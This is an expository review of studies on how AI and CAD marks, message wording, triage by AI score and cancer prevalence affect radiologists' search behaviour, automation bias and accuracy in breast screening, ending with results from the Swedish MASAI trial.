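Software can also show its result in words beside the image. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this with 152 student volunteers in four groups. Each student looked for masses in 300 images, 30 of which contained one. The computer was correct on about two thirds of the images.

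Two groups saw a message only on images that the computer classified as suspicious. It read "Cancer Present" for one group and "Cancer Likely" for the other. The remaining two groups saw a message on every image. For one group it read "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent", and for the other "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely".

The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest masses, though all four groups raised similar numbers of false alarms. Students relied more on the computer when every image had a message, as shown by a wider gap between how many masses they missed with a warning and without one. An all-clear may reassure people more than no message does, which is a concern for AI systems that give every examination a score.

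The comparison between "present" and "likely" is less convincing. Students who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the masses with a warning than of those without one, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. The experiments also had no group without messages, so they cannot show whether any of the wordings was better than no computer aid.

Showing the computer's uncertainty can still help, even though the word "likely" did poorly. In another set of laboratory experiments, volunteers searched for a target among six clusters of coloured dots. They did somewhat better when the colour of a mark showed how likely the computer rated a target to be than when the mark gave only a yes or no. This small advantage persisted when the computer marked only clusters that scored above a threshold. A graded mark helps people tell strong warnings from weak ones, whereas the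 word "likely" on every warning makes them all sound equally weak. However, searching coloured dots is very different from reading mammograms.

### Does searching first preserve skill?

These experiments measure how well people read with the software, not whether searching first preserves their skill without it. The argument that it does assumes that radiologists stay good at finding cancers by regularly searching whole images themselves. If the marks are visible from the start, the radiologist has less searching to do and gets less practice. A radiologist who sees the marks second still does a full unaided reading every time, and after some years should read better with the software off than a colleague who always had the marks in view.

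Search skill may fade without practice, but none of the experiments above tested this. It is also unclear how much practice would be enough. A radiologist who reads thousands of mammograms a year might keep the skill by searching a few hundred of them without the computer's marks.

The evidence that marks change how people search is better, and comes mostly from eye-tracking. Some of it suggests that when software is used as a second reader, people search less thoroughly before they see the marks. Kunar cites an experiment by Du-Crow's team in which people looked at less of the image when they knew that marks would follow than when they had no software. If radiologists do the same, they search slightly carelessly in their daily practice.

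Kunar doubts that this is a problem, because the students missed fewer masses when the boxes came second. But that result describes their final answers, so they could have searched poorly at first and then found what they had skipped once the boxes marked it. The first answer matters more for skill, and the experiments had no condition without boxes to compare it with.

The claim about long-term skill is still an assumption. Kunar's students took part in two sessions of about two hours, and Pacilè's radiologists in two sessions four weeks apart. To test the claim, researchers would have to assign some radiologists to search first and others to see the marks from the start, keep each group working that way for several years, and compare how much each group's accuracy without the software changed.

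Using the software as a second reader might even improve skill, because readers find out straight away where its marks differ from their own findings. Early CAD was poorly suited to teaching, since nearly all its marks were false. More accurate software could work better, provided that readers later learn which of these differences turned out to be cancer.

Screening programmes that use software this way could also store each provisional decision before the marks appear. Like having doctors write down their own ECG readings first, this would record something close to unaided performance, but it would take almost no extra time. The record would understate what readers can do alone if their first search is less careful than usual.

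## Eye-tracking studies of how marks change the search

An eye tracker, a camera that follows the reader's gaze across the screen, lets researchers study the search itself. The decision a reader makes before the marks appear does not show how carefully the reader searched, and asking readers where they looked would not work nearly as well as tracking their gaze. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a picture for three seconds and then tried to click on the places they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

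### What an eye tracker records

The eyes move in quick jumps, about four a second, and rest briefly in between. Researchers call these rests fixations and use them to calculate how soon the reader first looked at a cancer (time to first fixation), how long the gaze stayed on it in total (dwell time) and how much of the breast the reader looked at (coverage).

Coverage figures depend on an assumption about how far from the centre of gaze a reader can still notice something. Researchers express this distance as an angle, and one degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. For lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer, one team cited by Wu and Wolfe put the useful radius at 3.5 degrees. Another found that detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the centre of gaze. A circle with a 3.5-degree radius has almost twice the area of one with a 2.5-degree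 radius, so the same eye movements can produce very different coverage figures. Wu and Wolfe therefore trust comparisons between two conditions more than the coverage percentages.

Gaze can also help explain why a reader missed something. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the misses by how long the gaze had stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the results:

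| Type of miss | Where the radiologist looked | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never at the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | At the nodule, for less than 0.6 seconds | 25% |
| Decision error | At the nodule, for more than 0.6 seconds | 45% |

So in about 70% of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that the line between the last two types is rough, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. But many misses were not close to the line. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, radiologists in one study spent an average of 3.1 seconds looking at the nodules they saw but did not report.

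People can also look straight at something without noticing it. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan. Twenty of 24 radiologists searching for nodules did not report it, although they had looked at it for an average of a third of a second.

A reader can miss a cancer by skipping that part of the image (a search error) or by looking at the cancer and dismissing it (a decision error). A correct mark can prevent a search error by drawing the reader's eyes to the cancer, but it can prevent a decision error only by changing the reader's mind. When a reader misses an unmarked cancer, only eye tracking can show which error they made.

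### Drew's experiments with untrained searchers

In 2012 Trafton Drew and his colleagues in Boston published two experiments with 47 people without medical training. The participants searched for a target hidden in a noisy image, some with marks from a simulated CAD system and some without. The system marked 75% of the targets. Ridley's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* reports that people with CAD searched the images less completely. They spent much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest.

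In the first experiment, people without CAD found 81% of the targets. Those with CAD found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. Their overall detection rate was:

0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 56 ≈ 87%

The marks therefore raised detection by about six percentage points overall, even though people missed far more of the unmarked targets. The result would have been different with a system that marked fewer targets. If *p* is the share that it marks, people do equally well with and without it when:

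97*p* + 56(1 − *p*) = 81

This gives *p* ≈ 0.61, so a system that marked less than about 61% of the targets would do more harm than good. The gain on marked targets added 12 points to overall detection, and the loss on unmarked targets took away about 6. This is more favourable than the team's own assessment, quoted by Ridley, that the benefit and the loss roughly balanced.

The 61% break-even point assumes that people rely on the marks equally whatever their quality, but people who notice that a system misses many targets may search more for themselves. Radiologists also have training that Drew's participants lacked, so the figure may not apply to them. Still, the software in the English trial marked only about two thirds of the cancers in the test sets, which is close to the break-even point, and the trial found no significant change in readers' average accuracy.

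In Drew's second experiment, the marks were meant to help people judge whether an object was the target, more than to show them where to look. People with CAD again covered less of the image than people without it, but they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets. They did not benefit from the marks either.

Drew's team studied searches with the marks in view. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment, cited by Kunar, in which people covered less of the image when they expected marks to appear later. The participants were not radiologists, so it is uncertain how much this happens in clinics that use software as a second reader.

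### Radiologists with an accurate AI system

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions. The radiologists read 150 examinations with and without Transpara, a deep-learning system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Half the women had cancer.

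| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time to first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The changes in coverage, time spent looking at the cancer and area under the curve were statistically significant. The other changes were not, though the change in sensitivity was close (*p* = 0.06).

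With AI, the radiologists covered about a seventh less of the breast and read more accurately. Coverage was around 10%, but the researchers counted only tissue within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, and radiologists can take in a good deal without looking at it directly. In experiments that Wu and Wolfe describe, radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second could tell abnormal from normal better than chance, although they could not say where the abnormality was.

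The radiologists showed no sign of looking at the cancers any sooner with the marks, but they looked at each one for an extra second. This suggests that the AI helped them judge cancers more than find them, though they may have spent some of the extra second reading the score. Gommers said in an RSNA press release that low scores probably reassured the radiologists, while high scores made them take a second, more careful look.

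Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School wrote in an editorial, quoted by AuntMinnie, that the radiologists could have relied on the AI more, because on these examinations it did better alone than they did with its help. But the averages combine cancers the AI marked with any it missed. If it missed only a few, the radiologists could have done very badly on those and still improved overall.

### British readers and the cancers that AI missed

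Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit, a deep-learning system set to mark any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women with false marks. It also included 26 correctly marked cancers and six healthy women whom the AI correctly classified as normal. The median results for the cases that the AI got wrong include the drop in sensitivity that Sánchez reports:

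| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the 14 healthy women with false marks | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader therefore recalled ten of the 14 missed cancers when working alone and five or six with the AI. This drop of 32 percentage points is far larger than the seven-point drop in Taplin's study of early CAD. Familiarity with the cases probably doesn't explain it, because a reader who remembers a suspicious mammogram should be more likely to recall the patient.

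The readers recalled 61% of the healthy women with the AI, compared with 79% without it. This is surprising, because a false mark might be expected to encourage a recall. The AI's scores may explain the difference. AuntMinnie shows the mammogram of a healthy woman on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The readers may have taken such low scores as a sign that the spots were probably harmless.

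The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. Alberdi's readers recalled fewer women in every category with CAD, and a similar shift here could explain part of the drop in recalls for the missed cancers. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the odds of recall fell further for the missed cancers, to about a quarter of their earlier level, than for the healthy women with false marks, where they fell to about two fifths. These ratios are rough because they come from medians and each group had only 14 cases.

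A loss of 32 percentage points on 14 cancers means each reader missed about 4.5 more cancers. To make up for that, readers would have had to improve by about 17 points on the 26 correctly marked cancers. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in this set but would probably miss far fewer in ordinary screening, so readers would need a smaller gain to break even.

The changes in gaze were small. For the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Both rates are far below the usual four eye movements a second, so the researchers presumably counted only some fixations, perhaps those in particular parts of the image.

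Fixations also became slightly shorter in one group of cases, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but sources disagree about which group. AuntMinnie reports the drop for cancers that the AI missed, while the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports it for healthy women with false marks. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) agrees with the abstract and quotes the researchers on the "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. The researchers found no change in fixations when the AI was right.

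According to Hall, the researchers concluded that readers missed cancers because they searched less and paused less often. The gaze figures are weak evidence for that. A reader who makes slightly fewer fixations, a drop of less than one, might skip the spot with the cancer, or might look at it as before and dismiss it because the AI had not marked it. An average over the whole reading cannot distinguish between these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the readers' eyes reached each cancer they missed, as in Kundel and Nodine's work.

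### A pilot study with chest X-rays

Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. In the first session, boxes standing in for CAD correctly marked 96 of these lesions. Of the other 24, 12 had no box and 12 had one in the wrong place. In the second session, at least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

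On the images with a correctly marked lesion, the boxes drew the radiologists' eyes to it 1.3 seconds sooner. They then spent 1.3 seconds longer looking at the lesion and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Each reading took 4.9 seconds longer. In CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, readers using CAD software also noticed polyps sooner and spent more time on the scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention*.

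The order of the sessions may explain some of the difference in the chest X-ray study. The radiologists always read with the boxes first, so they may have searched less the second time because they had already seen the images. If so, the boxes increased coverage by less than the measured difference, or even not at all.

The accuracy results show how differently people can respond to the same marks. The percentages that Matsumoto and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of lesions found:

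| | Correctly marked lesions (96): with boxes | Same lesions: without boxes | Other lesions (24): with boxes | Same lesions: without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 80 | 67 | 17 | 14 |
| Radiologist 2 | 95 | 79 | 2 | 16 |
| Radiologist 3 | 82 | 61 | 13 | 11 |

Radiologist 2 found almost every lesion with a correct box and almost none of the others, and accepted eight of the 12 false boxes on healthy images. Overall sensitivity was 80.8% with the boxes and 79.2% without them, because the gains on marked lesions slightly outweighed the losses on the rest. This small difference does not show how much the boxes affected Radiologist 2.

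The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with the boxes on, so averaging the three hides a very large effect on Radiologist 2. Radiologist 2 relied on the boxes almost completely, even though all three knew that the boxes had a sensitivity of 80% and would miss one lesion in five.

### When a narrower search is neglect

Wu and Wolfe describe looking at less of an image as a hallmark of growing expertise, because experienced readers learn which areas rarely contain anything important. In one study of chest CT, radiologists searched 26% of the lung tissue on average, and that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

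A reader with AI may skip an area because the software has not marked it. This saves effort when the software is right, but when it is wrong, the reader may miss a cancer they would have found alone. Looking at less of the image could therefore mean efficiency or neglect, and the best way to tell is to check how many unmarked cancers the reader finds.

Coverage is not a reliable substitute for that check. In Drew's second experiment, people covered less of the image without missing significantly more of the unmarked targets. Radiologist 2 missed nearly all the lesions that had no correct box, despite covering slightly more of the lungs with the boxes than without them (a median of 52.9% against 46.8%). Those coverage figures come only from images with correctly marked lesions, where neglect of unmarked lesions would not show.

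### Whether the change outlasts the marks

A reader who searches less while the marks are on may go back to a full search when they are off. Radiologist 2 seems to have done so. In the first session, this radiologist found only two of the 24 lesions that had no correct box, but found 16 of the same 24 in the second session, when there were no boxes. This is automation bias without any sign of skill loss, but the radiologist had used the boxes for only one session, which is far too little to form a lasting habit.

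The British study cannot show the effects of long-term AI use either, because its readers had little experience with AI and read without it before reading with it.

To find out whether the change lasts, researchers could add eye tracking to a long-term comparison of users and non-users reading without the marks. The comparison needs non-users because coverage tends to fall with experience anyway. If users came to make more search errors than non-users, that would suggest they had stopped looking in places where they once found cancers. More decision errors would suggest they had become worse at judging what they saw.

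The right retraining would depend on which errors had increased. For decision errors, retraining could show readers the places where their gaze lingered but they reported nothing. In early work on lung nodules, a second look guided by such feedback improved performance by 16%, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*. However, Wu and Wolfe cite later experiments in which simply showing people where they had looked did not help.

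## How the share of cancers in the reading list changes detection

How often there is something to find affects how thoroughly people search, as marks do. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Half the women in Gommers's eye-tracking study and two thirds of those in the British one had cancer, but in ordinary screening the figure is below one in 100. The effect matters in practice because using AI scores for triage changes how rare cancer is in each reader's list.

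### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe's team asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when one image in 100 did.

When cancers are rare, some misses are slips of the finger, since a person who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row may press it again out of habit. Kunar and colleagues tested this with 24 people who looked for cancers pasted onto healthy mammograms. When 2% of the images contained a cancer, participants missed 18.5% of the cancers at first and 10.2% once they could correct their slips. When half the images contained one, they missed 1.8% and then 0.7%. Rarity therefore does increase misses, but laboratory figures without this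 correction probably exaggerate the effect for radiologists, who spend most of a minute on each examination.

Readers may be most likely to miss the rarest targets. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of banned item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been less familiar to the players. Some signs of breast cancer also fall below the 0.15% mark. Architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

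### Expert readers

The best test with mammogram readers took place at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms with invented names into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Fifty showed cancer. The cases arrived so slowly that they raised the share of cancers in the reading list only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

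| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The images came with CAD marks, which evidently did not prevent the misses.

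The clinic and the laboratory test differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But a needless recall harms a real patient and harms no one in a test, which gives radiologists a reason to say "yes" more freely in the test whatever the share of cancers. The researchers could not remove this problem, because radiologists would notice at once if half their clinic list had cancer, and a realistic laboratory list would need thousands of normal mammograms.

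Other studies of medical images found little or no effect. In 2003, David Gur's team reported that varying how often chest images showed nodules, rib fractures and other abnormalities made almost no difference to the area under the ROC curve. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, though the task may have been too easy to show one.

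### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Gur's result and Evans's are compatible if rarity changes how readily people say "yes" and not how well they can tell cancer from healthy tissue. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose every examination gives the reader some amount of evidence for cancer. The amounts for healthy women follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those for women with cancer follow the same distribution moved up by a distance *d′*. The reader recalls everyone above a threshold *t*, so:

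sensitivity = Φ(*d′* − *t*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*t*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A reader with a *d′* of 2.5 and a threshold of 1.3 recalls Φ(2.5 − 1.3), or 88%, of the women with cancer and Φ(−1.3), or 10%, of the others, which is close to American practice. If the same reader raises the threshold to 1.75, the figures fall to 77% and 4%. The reader's ability and the area under the ROC curve stay the same, so Gur's result does not rule out a change in the number of missed cancers. Gur's team later reanalysed its data and found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a change of threshold.

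Stricter reading makes sense when cancer is rare. If half the women have cancer, a reader who lowers the threshold from 1.75 to 1.3 finds two extra cancers for each extra false alarm. If 0.6% have it, the same change adds about 84 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

Rarity may also make people stop searching sooner. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied the share of images with a target and found that *d′* stayed the same, while both the threshold and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence. They concluded that people separately adjust how much evidence they need before calling an object a target and how long they search before giving up. Kunar and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment that supports the second adjustment, in which most misses of rare targets happened because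 people gave up before they had looked at the target.

Stopping the search early cannot fully explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they still did so when researchers made them slow down. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects this explanation entirely for searches in which the display keeps changing. In mammography, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) cites estimates that radiologists never searched the relevant area in 24% to 36% of misses, so a longer search could prevent only a minority of misses.

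A change of threshold only roughly explains Evans's figures. They give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test session, which suggests that the radiologists also searched better in the test. But with only 50 cancers, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Expecting more cancers may be enough to change how readers search. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays and varied only how many abnormal ones the radiologists expected. Those who expected more looked at more places and searched for longer, according to Kunar and colleagues.

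Rarity can even make people less strict when they get no feedback on their answers. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to say whether coloured dots were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. People told after each answer whether they were right became stricter about what counted as blue, while those who weren't told became less strict and called more of the purplish dots blue. Mammogram readers can learn within weeks that a woman they recalled was healthy, but a missed cancer may take years to surface. This lopsided feedback should make them stricter, although nobody has tested this explanation in screening.

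### An example of triage

Suppose AI scores 10,000 examinations that include 60 cancers. The 6,000 with the lowest scores include three cancers, and the 1,000 with the highest scores include 50. The last column shows how many more healthy women the reader described above would recall for each extra cancer found by lowering the threshold from 1.75 to 1.3.

| Reading list | Examinations | Cancers | Prevalence | False alarms per extra cancer |
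|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% | 84 |
| Without the lowest 6,000 | 4,000 | 57 | 1.4% | 35 |
| Top 1,000 only | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 10 |
| Lowest 6,000 only | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% | 1,000 |

If nobody reads the lowest 6,000 mammograms, the programme misses any of the three cancers among them that readers would have found. Suppose readers would have found 48 of the 60 cancers in the unsorted list, including one of those three. To find as many in the shorter list, they must find 48 of the remaining 57, one more than they would have found before. Readers who know that cancer is now more than twice as common in their list might well do this by recalling women more readily. They would also recall a larger share of the healthy women whose mammograms they read, but not necessarily more healthy women in total, because they can no longer recall any of the other 6,000 women by mistake.

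The top 1,000 should produce a bigger change. One woman in 20 has cancer, so a reader who recalls on slight suspicion will often be right. The recall rate would rise even if the reader's threshold did not change. If the reader recalls 42 of the 50 women with cancer and 80 of the 950 without, the rate is 12.2%, which would look alarming beside the roughly 4% on an ordinary British list. A programme that held readers to the usual rate would force them to miss cancers.

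The 6,000 examinations with the lowest scores carry the opposite risk if someone still reads them. A reader who sees one cancer in 2,000 examinations, and knows that the software found little, has good reason to read quickly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for instance, two radiologists read the examinations with the highest scores, and one read the rest, which made up most of the total.

The last column assumes that readers tell cancer from healthy tissue equally well in every list, which is unlikely. Healthy women in the top 1,000 are there because something on their mammograms looks like cancer, and the three cancers in the lowest 6,000 are probably faint. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) points out a related weakness in simulations of triage, which assume that radiologists would make the same decisions on a sorted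 list as they made on an unsorted one.

### Swedish readers with a list that was half cancers

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested that assumption with an extreme list of 758 mammograms from Stockholm's screening programme. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, who did not know the share of cancers, read the mammograms in pairs and discussed every examination that either had flagged. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, the AI system from the British eye-tracking study. The researchers also had access to the original screening radiologists' decisions about the same women.

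| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers and recalled 124 healthy women instead of six. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the reading list and lowered their threshold for recall without meaning to.

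A lower threshold alone does not explain these numbers well. The original readers' results correspond to a *d′* of about 2.4. Readers with that *d′* who recalled a third of the healthy women should find about 98% of the cancers, but the study radiologists found 81%. Some of the cancers may have been invisible at the time of screening, which the formula does not allow for. The study radiologists were also different people from the original readers, and they could not see earlier mammograms or learn about symptoms and past biopsies. So prevalence probably explains much of the change, but the study cannot show how much.

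The AI then moved the radiologists back towards ordinary screening. The researchers had set it to match the specificity of an average radiologist reading an unsorted list, which made it far too strict for a list that was half cancers. In the individual readings, the radiologists changed a "yes" to a "no" 168 times and a "no" to a "yes" only six times. Inconsistency between sessions alone should have produced less one-sided changes. Of the 168 changes to "no", 57 involved cancers. After discussion, the radiologists with AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

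This looks worse than it would be in a clinic, where nearly all the dropped suspicions would be false alarms. The radiologists also separated the two groups of women better with AI, with a *d′* of about 1.8 against 1.3 without it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish readers' drift towards the software's threshold from copying its mistakes, and suggest that a programme could use the drift on purpose. The programme would have to choose a threshold that suits each list, because one threshold for both the top 1,000 and the lowest 6,000 in the example above would be wrong for at least one of them.

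### Marks when cancers are rare

CAD marks also divide images into marked and unmarked groups, even when the reader sees all of them. In their second experiment, Kunar and colleagues added red boxes to the search for a pasted-in cancer. As in Kunar and Watson's experiments, the boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers and left 20% without a box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. The table gives the percentage of cancers that the 24 participants missed. The bottom row comes from the first experiment, which had different participants.

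| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| All cancers | 0.9% | 11.5% |
| No CAD in use | 0.7% | 10.2% |

When cancers were rare, participants missed a quarter of those without a box, more than twice the share that people missed when they had no CAD. Kunar and colleagues attributed this to overreliance. The effect may have been so strong because the boxes in effect split the reading list in two, and participants did worse on the images without boxes, where cancer was much rarer. In the 2% condition, 80 of the 1,250 images with a box contained a cancer (6.4%), compared with 20 of the 3,750 without one (0.5%).

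The "all cancers" row, which weights the three kinds of cancer by how often they occurred, shows no benefit from the boxes. Later experiments in the same paper did find a benefit. When participants had to look for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign, they missed 20% of the rare cancers without CAD and about 10% with it. But CAD also raised false alarms from 13% to about 36% of the healthy images, so much of the gain probably came from saying "yes" more often. With CAD, the miss rate was no higher when cancers were rare than when they were common, because participants missed more of the common cancers than they had without CAD.

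Participants in the 50% condition missed hardly any of the unmarked cancers. They had no medical training and usually answered in a second or two, but a test set with many cancers is probably also a poor guide to how radiologists will treat an unmarked image in ordinary screening.

### If someone switches the AI off

Triage could affect readers' own skill in three ways, and researchers have measured only part of one.

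At 59 seconds per examination, a reader would see a cancer about every 20 minutes in the top 1,000, compared with about every 2 hours 45 minutes in the unsorted list. That could be good practice, especially for readers who later learn which women had cancer. But they may also read fewer examinations altogether, and nobody has measured whether a higher share of cancers makes readers better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Laboratory work is only modestly encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and the only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. False alarms also rose, as they would if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without getting better at recognizing one.

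Readers would also see fewer normal mammograms, especially plainly normal ones. Healthy breasts vary a great deal, and part of the skill is knowing which odd-looking patterns are harmless. The loss might not matter, because the patterns most easily mistaken for cancer get high scores and would mostly stay in the list. Nobody seems to have measured this either.

The third effect is a recall threshold that no longer suits the examinations being read. The studies by Evans and Al-Bazzaz suggest that expert readers recall patients more readily when cancer is common. Neither study tested readers who returned to an unsorted list after months of reading a sorted one. If a reader from the top-1,000 list kept a threshold of 1.3 after the software went down, they would raise about 960 false alarms in 10,000 unsorted examinations, compared with 400 at a threshold of 1.75. A reader who had spent months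 on the lowest-scored examinations might instead recall too few patients and miss cancers.

Lyu's experiment with coloured dots suggests that an old threshold can persist. People who had become strict about calling dots blue while blue dots were rare stayed strict in the next block, when half the dots were blue again but nobody told them whether their answers were right. The effect lasted for part of a single online session. Radiologists might adjust within a day if they knew the list had changed, or they might take much longer because they find out so late what they missed.

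This would count as a fall in unaided performance, but it differs from losing the ability to see cancer and is easier to correct. A reader whose threshold has moved finds more cancers and raises more false alarms, or fewer of both, while *d′* stays the same. A reader who has lost ability has a lower *d′* and does worse on one measure without doing better on the other. A programme could begin to distinguish the two problems by comparing recalls and cancers found in the weeks after an AI outage with those from before it introduced triage, if enough readers were affected to give usable numbers.

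## Trials and large deployments of deep-learning AI in breast screening

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, radiologists in southern Sweden tested triage by AI score in routine screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening and remains the best evidence of how well radiologists and deep-learning software find cancers together.

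### How radiologists read with AI in MASAI

The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the score determined the reading:

| AI score | Radiologists | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious places |
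| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious places |

Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start, but they could see its marks only after they had finished reading the images. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was obviously false. As usual in that region, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, and radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

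The researchers showed radiologists the scores to take advantage of the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and to miss fewer cancers in women with high scores.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This made the comparison fairer and meant that they kept reading without AI in about half their sessions.

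### MASAI's results

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found, recalls and readings. The last three rows come from the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
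| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44.2% fewer readings. The reduction in readings was less than half because 3,800 examinations (7.2%) had a score of 10 and went to a second reader, and because each consensus meeting counted as two more readings in both groups.

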